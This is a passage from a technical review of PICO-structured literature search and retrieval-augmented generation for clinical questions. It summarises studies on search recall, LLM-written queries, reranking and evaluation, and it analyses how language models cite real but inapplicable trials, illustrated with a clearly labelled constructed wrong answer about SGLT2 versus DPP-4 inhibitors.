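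The actual shares were 100% for populations and interventions and at least 90% for comparisons and outcomes, according to a follow-up study, *Performance of conceptual framework elements for the retrieval of qualitative health literature* (Frandsen, Lindhardt and Eriksen, 2021). By the formula above, a search on all four elements could miss up to a fifth of the relevant studies. That loss is serious for a systematic reviewer, who needs all of them, but often tolerable for a doctor who needs one good trial. Real losses are probably larger, because the method assumes that the searcher thinks of every synonym.

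The follow-up applied the same method to 101 qualitative studies, such as interviews with patients, from 12 reviews. A search on population and type of research would have found 96.0% of them. Adding the outcome reduced this to 76.8%, adding the intervention or topic to 73.3%, and adding the context to 58.1%. For example, a review of how health workers communicate with parents about childhood vaccination included a study of parents who chose alternative vaccination schedules, but that study's record didn't mention communication. Drug trials nearly always name the drug, so the intervention is a much safer search term for trials than for qualitative studies.

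Outcomes are hard to search for because an abstract has room for only a few of the outcomes that a trial measured, and researchers describe the same outcome in many ways. For example, "major adverse cardiac events" and "death from vascular causes, nonfatal infarction or stroke" have no word in common. Selective reporting can also bias the search. If researchers tend to mention an outcome in the abstract mainly when the drug improved it, a search for that outcome will overrepresent favourable trials.

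### A trial of PICO templates in PubMed

Librarians often teach PICO as a way to search better. Schardt, Adams and colleagues (2007) tested this in a small randomized trial, *Utilization of the PICO framework to improve searching PubMed for clinical questions*. They gave 31 doctors in training the same three clinical questions and assigned each doctor to one of three ways of searching PubMed. The first group filled in a template with a box for each PICO element and a choice of study design. The second had a PICO template with PubMed's Clinical Queries, which filter results by type of question, such as treatment or prognosis. The third used the standard PubMed website.

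The researchers decided which articles were relevant and calculated the precision of each doctor's final set. The third group had 11 doctors, but one doctor's saved searches were unusable, so each result comes from 10 people.

| Question | PICO template | PICO template with Clinical Queries | Standard PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does body mass index affect mortality in obese patients having heart bypass surgery? | 35% | 28% | 20% |
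| Does a feeding tube prolong survival in dementia? | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Is an ACE inhibitor alone better than a diuretic alone for high blood pressure in African American patients? | 1% | 1% (0% in the abstract) | 0% |

The PICO groups did slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlap. For the first question, the intervals run from 16 to 54% with the first template and from 11 to 29% with standard PubMed. Schardt and colleagues described the result as a possible trend and called for a larger study.

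Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to PICO, because the templates also prompted the doctors to choose a study design or type of question. With the second template, 25 of the 30 searches used Clinical Queries, compared with 2 of the 30 on the standard website, where the option was less visible. However, the PICO groups were at a disadvantage because they had to search on handheld devices, which none of them had used for PubMed before. All three groups also received already well-formed questions, so the trial doesn't measure whether PICO helps a doctor to formulate one.

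The third question, like the running question, compares two drug classes in a particular population. Of the 30 searches for it, 27 found nothing relevant. Most of the doctors typed "African Americans", which PubMed translated into a subject heading with 29,077 articles. Most of the relevant articles used the word "blacks" or had a broader heading, which covered 48,195 articles. The template prompted the doctors to enter a population but didn't supply other terms for it.

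### Matching a term to its element

An ordinary Boolean search matches a term regardless of its role in a study, so a search for weight loss as a treatment also returns studies that measured it as an outcome. Scells, Zuccon and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating the Framing of Clinical Questions via PICO*, tried to prevent this by requiring each search term to appear in the corresponding PICO element of a record. They used software to label the elements in 26 million records and had two people with medical training label the terms in 94 search strategies from Cochrane reviews. They then ran each search with and without the restriction.

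The restricted searches returned 46% fewer studies. Precision rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, but recall fell from 76% to 65%. Some of that loss probably came from labelling errors, since a wrongly labelled study disappears from the results. The 65% also somewhat overstates the recall a real searcher would get, because the researchers went back to the ordinary search whenever it found relevant studies and the restricted one found none. A real searcher wouldn't know when to do that.

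Scells and colleagues also tried removing only the restrictions that had lowered recall, which kept recall at 76% and still cut the number of studies by 43%. They had to use the list of correct studies to decide which restrictions to remove, so the result shows only how well the method could work. The software could not label comparisons, which matter most for distinguishing CREDENCE from a trial that directly compares the two drug classes. Outcomes were rare because only 18 of the 94 search strategies contained an outcome term, compared with 80 for interventions and 78 for populations.

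A much simpler filter keeps only records whose titles contain chosen keywords. In *Expediting citation screening using PICo-based title-only screening*, this filter cut the number of records to screen by a median of 53% across ten reviews, and nine of the ten lost none of their included studies. The amount of work saved depended on the keywords. For a review of preventing seizures after brain injury, one reviewer added "epilepsy" and saved 42% of the work, while the other four saved 78%.

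### Reranking what a search returns

A system can avoid some of these losses by searching broadly and using PICO only to put the results in order. In 2007, Demner-Fushman and Lin, in *Answering Clinical Questions with Knowledge-Based and Statistical Techniques*, described an early system of this kind. Their example is a question about whether acetaminophen or ibuprofen is better at reducing fever in children with an acute illness. The doctor enters the four elements and the type of task, here choosing a therapy, in a form. The system then works in four steps:

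1. PubMed returns an initial list of abstracts.
2. Programs that combine medical vocabularies with statistics extract the PICO elements from each abstract.
3. A matching program compares these with the elements in the form and scores each abstract, taking account of the type of task and the strength of the evidence.
4. The system reorders the list and takes sentences about outcomes from the best abstracts as its answer.

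In the example, the answer is one sentence: ibuprofen lowered temperature more and for longer, with the evidence graded A. Only evidence on outcomes that matter to patients can get the top two grades. A trial that measured only blood sugar would therefore get a low evidence grade as well as match poorly on the outcome.

Demner-Fushman and Lin preferred a form to a free-text question because an empty box shows the doctor what is missing. They wanted to extract the PICO elements from all of PubMed's abstracts in advance, but they lacked the computing power to process over 15 million records. On a collection of real clinical questions, their reranking ordered the results significantly better than PubMed did. Reranking can't recover a study that the first search missed, so the first search still needs high recall.

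### Combining four scores into one

Embeddings can take over the matching step from hand-built vocabularies. Instead of computing one vector for a whole abstract, a system can compute one for each element and compare it with the same element of the question:

*s*_e = similarity(*q*_e, *d*_e), for *e* = P, I, C, O

A low *s*_C then shows that the comparison is the poor match. But a ranked list needs one number per study, so the system has to combine the four scores. Scells and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Boudin, Nie and Dawes, who built a separate statistical model of the words in each element and gave some elements more weight than others. This method brought only limited improvement, and there was no principled way to choose the weights.

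The choice of rule can reverse the order. Take two new imaginary studies:

| Study | P | I | C | O | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.725 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Ranking by the mean puts study A first, because its three excellent matches make up for the missing outcome, while ranking by the minimum puts study B first, because only each study's worst-matching element counts.

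If study A measured blood sugar and the question is about heart attacks, the minimum is right, because a blood sugar result doesn't show how many people had heart attacks, however similar the patients and drugs are. But the zero for outcome may only mean that the abstract doesn't mention heart attacks, although the full paper reports them. The minimum would then put the best study at the bottom of the list. The mean therefore suits the first ranking, when the system has read only abstracts and can still fetch the full text, and the minimum suits the last check before the answer, when the system knows what each study measured.

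Study B also needs a closer look. A score of 0.7 may be reasonable for a population, since results from patients with slightly better kidney function than those in the question are still informative. For a comparison, the same score could mean that the study used another diabetes drug, such as glimepiride instead of a DPP-4 inhibitor. The two names appear in similar texts, so their embeddings may be close even though a trial of one doesn't answer a question about the other.

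Weighting the elements is a compromise between the two rules, but the order can depend on very small changes in the weights. With equal weights of 0.25, study A ranks first. If the outcome's weight rises to 0.28 and the other three fall to 0.24 each, study B ranks first. The GRADE guidance supports a high weight for outcomes, but it is too general to determine whether that weight should be 0.25 or 0.28.

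Neither rule works well for the running question. Suppose the six real trials get 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "mostly", 0.5 for "partly" and 0 for "no". Every trial has at least one "no", so the minimum gives all six a score of zero. The mean gives CREDENCE 0.725 and the other five 0.625 each. CARMELINA, which is needed for the indirect comparison, ties with CAROLINA, which is nearly irrelevant. They tie because CARMELINA is useful only together with a trial such as CREDENCE, and scoring one study at a time can't represent that. A system that keeps the four scores separate can look for such pairs by searching the candidates for one trial of each drug class against the same control, in similar patients and with the same outcome.

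### Language models that write the search

The hard part of a Boolean search is thinking of all the synonyms, a task well suited to a language model. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) split the work of writing a search into four prompts, each using the output of the one before. GPT-4o-mini first extracts the PICO elements from a review's aim, then turns them into main concepts. Next, it lists keywords for each concept, including spelling variants, abbreviations and members of a group. For "SGLT2 inhibitors", the members would be canagliflozin and the other drugs in the class. Finally, it links each concept's keywords with OR and the concepts with AND.

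The researchers tested this on 81 published systematic reviews by checking how many of each review's studies the new search found. Average recall was 87%, and 62 of the 81 searches found every study. When they skipped the first prompt and used PICO elements that an earlier project had extracted from the same reviews, recall fell to 62%, and 18 searches found none. An incomplete or badly worded element at the start can therefore make the rest of the search fail. In three of five failed searches that Nasser and colleagues examined, a better statement of the review's aim brought recall to 100%.

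These figures are more favourable than a doctor could expect. The program derived each aim from the title and abstract of the finished review, whose authors already knew what they had found. The researchers also left out searches that returned more than 1,000 records, and they did not report precision, because a later screening step removes irrelevant studies. But precision matters for a RAG system that passes only a few studies to the model.

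Search accuracy also depends on the model. In *Large language models streamline automated systematic review*, Chen and Zhang (2025) gave three older models the PICO elements of one review on anaesthesia for hip surgery. GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored 0.78 and 0.79 for search accuracy, and Mistral 8x7B scored 0.67.

A search that uses a language model can complement an existing one. In 2025, Trip Database compared its PICO search, largely unchanged since 2012, with a new one that uses language models. The test question was about diagnosing blood clots in the leg, with a blood test as the intervention and ultrasound as the comparison. The results overlapped, but each search found four relevant articles that the other missed. The company had planned to replace the old search but decided to combine the two. The comparison covered only one question, but running both searches takes little extra effort.

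### Quicker, a full pipeline

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Clinical Recommendations*, describe Quicker, a system that uses PICO from the first question to the final recommendation. It splits the question into elements, searches PubMed, screens the results, assesses the evidence by GRADE and drafts a recommendation. A user can review and correct each step. The researchers tested it on the published records of three clinical guidelines, on rheumatoid arthritis, dementia and chronic kidney disease. The guideline searches had returned nearly 26,200 records, and the experts had rejected 99.49% of them.

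GPT-4o writes a Boolean search query, receives the results and any error messages, and can revise the query for up to five rounds. Average recall was 59.4%, compared with 57.8% for the experts' own searches. A version that wrote the query only once had lower recall in all three fields, by 7 percentage points for dementia, 16 for kidney disease and 23 for arthritis. The best version still missed about 40% of the studies, which later steps could not recover.

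Quicker then screens titles and abstracts by asking the model about each record three times and counting the votes. When a record needed two votes to be kept, a direct prompt kept 87% of the relevant studies at a precision of 29%. A prompt that told the model to reason step by step kept 95%, but precision fell to 12%. The test used records from the experts' searches, so the percentages apply only to studies that a search has already found.

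The last screening step compares the full text with the question on population, intervention and comparison. Li and colleagues left out the outcome because it varies so much between studies. When they required all three elements to match, Quicker kept all the relevant dementia studies and 98% of those on kidney disease, but only 66% of those on arthritis. It wrongly excluded studies mainly because they were indirect evidence, which the guideline experts had accepted although it didn't match the question exactly. When the researchers required only two matches, recall rose to about 96% overall, but precision fell by 29 percentage points for dementia, 27 for arthritis and 11 for kidney disease.

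For the running question, the three-match rule would make Quicker reject CREDENCE, because it used a placebo, but accept the imaginary trial that compared the two drug classes on blood sugar in patients with impaired kidneys. That reverses the order of priority under the GRADE ranking. Under the two-match rule, CREDENCE could pass on its population and intervention, and CARMELINA on its population and comparison. The trial of dapagliflozin against saxagliptin would also pass, on its drugs alone, but Quicker would have to set aside its HbA1c result later, when it assesses the evidence for each outcome.

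In a test of the whole system, a medical postgraduate took 20 to 40 minutes to answer each of four questions about rheumatoid arthritis with Quicker. The system's running time averaged about 19 minutes. That is very fast for a guideline panel but too slow for a doctor during a consultation.

### PICOs-RAG on patients' questions

PICOs-RAG, by Sun and colleagues, is meant for quick answers to patients and does much less checking. The method has five steps:

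1. Classify the question by medical discipline, such as internal medicine. A classifier trained for this chose the right one of 22 disciplines in 70.2% of cases.
2. Have a language model rewrite the question in professional terms, with the discipline as a guide to which details matter.
3. Have the model extract the PICO elements from the rewritten question.
4. Turn the elements into embeddings and retrieve the closest passages from a collection of medical guidelines and literature.
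5. Give the passages and the rewritten question to a model, which writes the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 500 randomly chosen questions from webMedQA, a collection of Chinese questions and answers from online medical forums. Their main model was Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters. They compared the method with ordinary RAG, which searches with the patient's own words, and judged the answers in two ways. In method A, Baichuan2-13B checked whether the answer contained the "best answer" chosen by the person who asked the question. In method B, GPT-4o-mini received the best answer too, but relied more on its own knowledge to judge whether the answer was correct overall.

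| Answering model | Method A, ordinary RAG | Method A, PICOs-RAG | Method B, ordinary RAG | Method B, PICOs-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 78.6% | 84.8% | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 74.6% | 19.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 42.8% | 78.0% | 18.6% | 6.2% |

PICOs-RAG scored higher in five of the six comparisons. To find out which steps were responsible, the researchers removed them one at a time, with Baichuan2-13B as the answering model:

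| Version | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Full PICOs-RAG | 84.8% | 39.4% |
| Without classification | 72.8% | 41.0% |
| Without rewriting | 64.6% | 22.6% |
| Without PICO extraction | 70.4% | 21.8% |
| Without the comparison (P, I and O only) | 82.6% | 39.2% |

By method A, PICO extraction, question rewriting and classification together gained 6.2 percentage points over ordinary RAG, which scored 78.6%. This is a fairer estimate of what the method adds than the 14.4-point gain over the version without extraction, because that version scored only 70.4%, below ordinary RAG. Rewriting the question without extracting the elements seems to have lowered the score, probably because the longer text brought irrelevant words into the search. Extracting the elements from the original question without rewriting it scored lower still, at 64.6%, so the two steps helped only in combination.

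Leaving out the comparison lowered the score by 2.2 points, or 11 answers out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. Comparisons may still matter, because patients on a forum rarely compare two treatments, and when they do, the comparison may end up in another element. In the paper's own example, a parent asks whether a two-month-old baby with an inflamed heart should stay in hospital. The extracted "intervention" is the whole choice between further treatment in hospital and discharge, so it already includes both sides of the comparison. The loss could be much larger for a doctor choosing between SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors.

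The judging also has problems. Baichuan2-13B was the judge in method A and GPT-4o-mini in method B, and each gave its own answers the highest score. This might be a coincidence, but a model may well favour answers that resemble its own. The best answers are also a weak standard, because patients chose them and may have preferred a reassuring reply to a correct one.

The two methods gave opposite results for Llama 3. When PICOs-RAG replaced ordinary RAG, its score rose from 42.8% to 78.0% by method A but fell from 18.6% to 6.2% by method B. Sun and colleagues explain that method B counted any answer in a language other than Chinese as wrong, and Llama 3 tended to answer in English. If so, the 6.2% mostly reflects the language of the answers rather than their medical accuracy. It is also unclear why the score was three times as high with ordinary RAG.

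The researchers judged only the answers and did not measure the search's precision or recall. Their evidence for better retrieval is the example of the four-year-old nephew, in which the improved search still returned a 15-year-old's case. A filter that treated age as a number could have excluded the older boy.

### Whether the gains carry over to newer models

Baichuan2-13B and GPT-4o-mini are small, old models by the standards of late 2026. The best current models can plan a search, read the results and search again, and they would probably restate a patient's vague question in clinical terms without a separate step. The method A results fit this expectation, since models that scored higher with ordinary RAG gained less. The gain was 35 points for Llama 3, which scored lowest, 8 for GPT-4o-mini and 6 for Baichuan2-13B, which scored highest. But three models are too few to establish a trend,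 and method B shows no such pattern.

In Quicker, recall rose when GPT-4o could revise its queries, which is some evidence that repeated searching itself helps. But both versions of the search started from PICO elements, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that plans its own searches still needs them. A direct test would run the same 2026 model on the same database and questions, with and without an explicit PICO step, and count how many of the retrieved studies match the question on each element.

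A stronger model can rewrite a question itself, so a separate rewriting step will probably lose most of its value. Labels in the database are more likely to stay useful, because without them even a model that plans well has to retrieve every trial that mentions both SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors and read them one by one. A capable model can do that for twenty abstracts, but for several thousand it would be slow and expensive.

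## How mismatched evidence leads to confident wrong answers

A good search for the running question returns CREDENCE, because its participants closely resemble the patients in the question. If a language model then writes an answer from CREDENCE without mentioning that the trial compared canagliflozin with placebo, it can mislead the doctor by giving a correct figure from a real study that didn't address the question.

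### How the error develops

With CREDENCE, the error can develop in five steps:

1. The search ranks the trial near the top because its abstract shares most of the question's vocabulary: type 2 diabetes, kidney disease, an SGLT2 inhibitor and cardiovascular events.
2. One element differs. The trial's comparison is placebo, while the question is about DPP-4 inhibitors.
3. The model shortens the result, so "a 20% lower rate than with placebo" becomes "a 20% lower rate".
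4. The model joins the shortened result to the wording of the question, and the 20% now looks like the advantage over DPP-4 inhibitors.
5. The system adds a citation. A doctor who opens it finds the right drug and the 20%, and has little reason to read further.

The third step is hard to prevent because shortening is normally useful. In a summary of CREDENCE alone, a writer could mention the placebo once and then leave it out. The omission does harm only when the question has a different comparison, so a model must check the study against the question to choose which qualifiers to keep. The phrase to keep could be "as measured by HbA1c" if the mismatch is in the outcome, or "in patients with normal kidneys" if it is in the population.

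Some evidence suggests that language models drop qualifiers even when they have the source text. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) had a model write questions and answers from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews. People checked a sample and accepted 85% of it. One recurring fault was that the model sometimes relied on a single sentence, so the result was faithful to that sentence but not to the abstract as a whole. The model also tended toward confident conclusions and sometimes overlooked an explicit statement that the evidence was of low or very low certainty.

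### A wrong answer to the running question

The following answer is constructed, but the trials in it are real and the figures are correct.

> Yes, SGLT2 inhibitors reduce cardiovascular events more than DPP-4 inhibitors do in patients with type 2 diabetes and moderate renal impairment. In CREDENCE, canagliflozin reduced the rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke by 20%. CANVAS, which had 10,142 participants, confirmed the benefit with a 14% reduction. In a head-to-head trial, dapagliflozin was more effective than saxagliptin. An SGLT2 inhibitor is therefore the proven choice for protecting this patient's heart.

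| Part of the answer | What is wrong | Element |
|---|---|---|
| "more than DPP-4 inhibitors do" | None of the cited trials compared the two classes on cardiovascular events | Comparison, outcome |
| CREDENCE, 20% | The reduction is relative to placebo | Comparison |
| CANVAS, 14% | The reduction is relative to placebo, and most participants had better kidneys | Comparison, population |
| Dapagliflozin "more effective" | The trial measured HbA1c over 24 weeks, in patients taking metformin | Outcome, population |
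| "proven" | The claim needs an indirect comparison, which the answer doesn't make | Comparison |

The sentence about dapagliflozin is probably the most misleading. It is the only one about a trial of both drug classes, so it seems to supply the comparison that CREDENCE and CANVAS lack. A reader can easily combine the heart benefit from those two trials with the better result against a DPP-4 inhibitor from the third, although no single trial found both.

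The opening claim may still be true. The indirect comparison in the earlier section gave a hazard ratio of 0.78 in favour of the SGLT2 inhibitor, so a doctor who followed the constructed answer would probably choose well. But the doctor wouldn't know that the interval around that ratio came close to including no difference, or that the two trials compared had enrolled somewhat different patients.

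The same steps lead to a false conclusion if the question changes slightly. Suppose the doctor asks whether DPP-4 inhibitors prevent cardiovascular events in these patients. Saxagliptin lowered HbA1c in the head-to-head trial, and a model that shortened this to "saxagliptin was effective" could answer yes. But CARMELINA measured cardiovascular events and found no benefit from linagliptin. This kind of mistake would have been far more harmful with the heart rhythm drugs of the 1980s, which increased deaths.

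### Faithful but inapplicable answers

A faithful but inapplicable answer reports its source correctly, but the source doesn't address the question. An invented claim has no source, and a misreported claim has a source that doesn't support it. Each of these three errors needs a different check.

| Error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | A citation to a trial of canagliflozin against linagliptin that never took place | Look up the citation |
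| Misreported source | "CREDENCE found a 40% reduction" | Compare the figure with the paper |
| Faithful but inapplicable answer | "CREDENCE found a 20% reduction", in reply to a question about DPP-4 inhibitors | Compare the study's PICO elements with the question's |

Software that checks each sentence against its cited paper would pass the constructed answer's sentences on CREDENCE and CANVAS. It might flag the opening claim, but only if that claim had a citation. Many systems cite papers for specific findings but not for the overall conclusion.

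Language models can misapply real evidence as well as invent it. *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations* examined 103 simulated treatment sessions on two kinds of leukaemia. In nine sessions the models fabricated evidence, including false results for a leukaemia drug that they attributed to a named trial. In 4 of the 50 sessions on acute myeloid leukaemia, they used information from related blood diseases. One recommended blinatumomab, which treats a different leukaemia. Looking up the drug would confirm that it treats leukaemia, so only checking the population exposes the error. Both faults were less common than departures from guidelines, which occurred in 35 sessions. These were simulations, so the counts don't show how often a retrieval system would make the same mistakes.

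Retrieval makes invented citations much rarer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

Retrieval alone doesn't guarantee that a model, especially a small one, will cite only the passages it receives. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 37.8% of the references from Llama 3.1 were not among the passages it had received, and the researchers could not verify 77.2% of those. About 29% of all its references were therefore unverifiable, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o.

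When nearly every citation leads to a real paper, a doctor learns little by confirming that a paper exists. An answer with 33 genuine citations, the average in the OpenEvidence sample, looks thoroughly checked even if most of the studies compared the drug with placebo rather than the treatment the doctor asked about, and few doctors will read all 33 papers to find out.

### The Wisconsin paper on OpenEvidence

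Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have published examples of such errors in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence gave incorrect dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. It also summarised research that did not apply to a question about managing miscarriage.

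A pharmacist can catch the dosing error by checking the number against the drug's official label. The miscarriage error is harder to catch because the research was real. The university also refers to "misread research", so the summary may have been inaccurate as well as inapplicable.

Studies of miscarriage treatment can fail to match a clinical question in several ways. Doctors use some of the same drugs to treat a miscarriage and to end a continuing pregnancy, so a search on the drug names returns studies of both populations. Even among miscarriages, a treatment may work differently depending on whether the body has already begun to expel the pregnancy. Studies also differ in the outcome they measure, such as whether the patient needed surgery afterwards or how much she bled. A single error can't show which PICO element a tool gets wrong most often.

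The paper also cannot provide an error rate. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin group of health librarians, describes the method as a literature review plus specific queries about drug treatment. Researchers who choose queries to demonstrate a problem can show that it exists, but the share of failures depends on how they chose the queries. To estimate a rate, they would need to take a random sample of clinicians' questions and judge every answer, including the good ones.

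WHSLA also says that research on AI tools has largely overlooked errors in summarising sources. More studies of OpenEvidence exist, but *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes the evidence as heterogeneous. Even a low error rate would matter at the platform's scale. If one answer in 1,000 applied the wrong study, the 271 million questions in the *JAMA* analysis would have produced about 271,000 such answers in two and a half years.

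### What happens when a model cites irrelevant passages

Kim and colleagues measured the process at each stage. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements on 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, which answered the same 200 queries with and without retrieval. The researchers used three measures for the retrieved passages, where *k* is the number of passages per query:

Precision@*k* = relevant passages in the top *k* / *k*

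Miss@*k* = queries with no relevant passage in the top *k* / all queries

Coverage@*k* = must-have statements supported by at least one of the top *k* / all must-have statements

With 16 passages per query, the results were:

| Measure | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Miss@16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage@16 | 40% | 26% | 33% |

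The overall coverage of 33% comes from the paper's main results and is lower than the 40.7% given earlier for the same measure. Retrieval was worse for the exam-style questions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the questions' dense detail about symptoms and medical history. Those details describe the population, the P in PICO, so a fuller description of the patient can make the results of an ordinary embedding search worse.

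The models then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. On average, GPT-4o cited 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per query, and Llama 3.1 cited 1.6 irrelevant and 1.2 relevant. The share of answers without factual errors fell when the models were given retrieved text, by 6 percentage points from 68.0% for GPT-4o and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama 3.1.

The experts also judged each statement separately. When Llama 3.1 cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Irrelevant passages may not have caused the whole difference, since a model is more likely to cite them when the question is difficult and the search has found nothing better.

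GPT-4o's 95.2% measures only whether statements are true, and a true statement can still have a citation that doesn't help answer the question. The model may have drawn the fact from its training data and then attached the closest match among the papers it retrieved. Readers would then trust the statement because of a source that had nothing to do with it.

The experts did not judge relevance by PICO, so CREDENCE would count as relevant to the running question if the expert answer included the benefit over placebo. Some of the 22% of passages that passed the test may therefore have had a mismatched element too.

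### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies, filtering and query reformulation. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on the experts' relevance judgements and used it to filter out passages before the answering model received them. To reformulate the query, they used the answering model's first response as a new search query. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 on five sets of medical exam questions, with 32 passages per question.

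| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | Filtering | Reformulation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

The largest reported gain is 12 percentage points on MedMCQA, from 52.8% to 64.8%. Ordinary RAG alone reached 62.0%, so the two remedies added only 2.8 points. They helped more on MedQA, where ordinary RAG lowered accuracy and the two remedies together scored 10.4 points higher than ordinary RAG. GPT-4o's best results were 3.4 points above no retrieval on MedMCQA and 6.6 points above it on MedXpertQA. It did not improve on the other three datasets, where it already scored well.

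These gains are in choosing the right exam answer, and neither remedy checks PICO elements. A filter trained on general relevance would probably keep CREDENCE for the running question, correctly, but the model could still omit that the trial's comparison was placebo. To prevent this, the filter would have to pass on a label such as "comparison: placebo, not DPP-4 inhibitor" along with the text.

Using the first response as a query could reinforce a mismatch. If that response treats the question as comparing SGLT2 inhibitors with placebo, the second search will favour placebo trials, and the system will have more citations for the wrong comparison. A system can avoid this by keeping the user's original PICO elements fixed and rewriting only the synonyms.

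### Similar abstracts compared with random ones

Wang and Chen compared how language models answer when given text on the right topic and text on the wrong one. They asked the models 8,530 questions based on Cochrane reviews, with "yes", "no" and "no evidence" as the possible answers. They varied the text supplied with the question: the abstract it was based on, up to three other abstracts from a PubMed search, or a random abstract. The figures below are from an early version of the study.

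| Text supplied | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Source abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Similar abstracts from PubMed, without the source | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| Random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

The published abstract reports a 23% gain from PubMed retrieval. The GPT-5 figures with added text are less reliable than the others because the researchers extrapolated them from 500 questions that the model had previously got wrong.

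Random abstracts lowered accuracy by only two or three points, so the models could mostly ignore text that was clearly about something else. Similar abstracts raised accuracy considerably. This is evidence against discarding every study that doesn't match the question exactly, because doing so would discard many of the abstracts that helped.

Still, accuracy was nearly 12 points lower with similar abstracts than with the source for GPT-4o-mini, and 18 points lower for GPT-5. Some of that gap must come from searches that found nothing useful. Some may come from abstracts that answered a slightly different question, which are harder for the models to ignore than random ones. The averages don't separate these causes. A net gain of 20 points could mean that the abstracts corrected 20% of the answers and made none wrong, or corrected 30% and made 10% wrong. To find out, researchers would have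 to count the answers that changed from right to wrong and compare the PICO elements of the abstracts responsible.

The similar abstracts may also have been unusually helpful. PubMed can contain several versions of a Cochrane review, as well as reports of the trials in it, so removing the source review doesn't necessarily remove its findings. For many clinical questions, including the running example, no review has settled the answer.

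### One trial counted several times

Repeated reports of the same trial can make mismatched evidence look stronger than it is. CREDENCE's results appear in the trial's own report, in an analysis pooled with CANVAS, in network meta-analyses and in many narrative reviews. A search for the running question might return five of these. The answer would then have five citations, although the evidence still comes from the same 4,401 participants and the comparison is still placebo.

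Counting the same trial more than once can make its result look much more certain. CREDENCE's hazard ratio was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.95. If someone mistook five reports of this trial for five independent trials with the same result, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √5 and the interval would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.86. A language model may give the reader the same impression by writing "multiple studies confirm", although it doesn't normally do this calculation.

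A system can group papers by trial before counting them. Trial reports usually include a registration number, and when one is missing, the system can use the trial's name or number of participants. Reviews are harder to group because the system has to find out which trials each one included.

### Leading questions and altered evidence

The wording of a question can also introduce a mismatch. A doctor might ask, "Why do SGLT2 inhibitors protect the heart better than DPP-4 inhibitors in kidney disease?" This assumes that they do, which is what the running question is meant to find out. A search on that wording favours articles about how the drugs work, and the model can then explain the difference fluently without establishing that it exists.

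Searching by PICO elements helps because the leading question and the neutral one share all four, so the system will retrieve the same studies for both. The model that writes the answer should also receive the neutral version, or it may still explain the advantage that the leading question assumes.

Developers can test whether a model uses a PICO element by altering the evidence. They could take the CREDENCE abstract, replace "placebo" with "linagliptin" throughout, and ask the running question with each version. Only the altered abstract would support a direct "yes", so if the model gives the same confident answer to both, it isn't using the comparison. The test should also include edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a different trial name, because a model that changes its answer after every edit isn't using the elements properly either.

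Changing the study's result instead, for example from 20% fewer events to 20% more, tests only whether the model follows its source. A model could pass that test and still apply CREDENCE to the wrong comparison. Training a model only to follow the supplied text may therefore reduce invented claims without reducing claims that match the source but don't apply to the question.

### Whether retrieval or the use of evidence is the limit

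Developers should improve the search if retrieval is the main problem, but a better search will help less if the model fails to use the results. The two experiments support different conclusions about which problem matters more.

Wang and Chen found that the right abstract raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 31 points, but Kim and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from retrieval. When a retrieved passage contained a necessary fact and GPT-4o cited that passage, the answer included the fact 71.7% of the time. Without retrieval, the model had included 68.2% of the same facts from memory. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 50.5% to 56.9% with retrieval. Even a search that found every necessary passage might therefore add only a few points unless the models also became better at using those passages.

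Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Wang and Chen asked for a one-word answer to a question written from a single abstract, so the answer was easy to find in the right abstract. In the other experiment, an adequate answer needed about ten facts, which the model had to find among 16 mostly irrelevant passages. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages. A doctor's question is usually closer to the second task.

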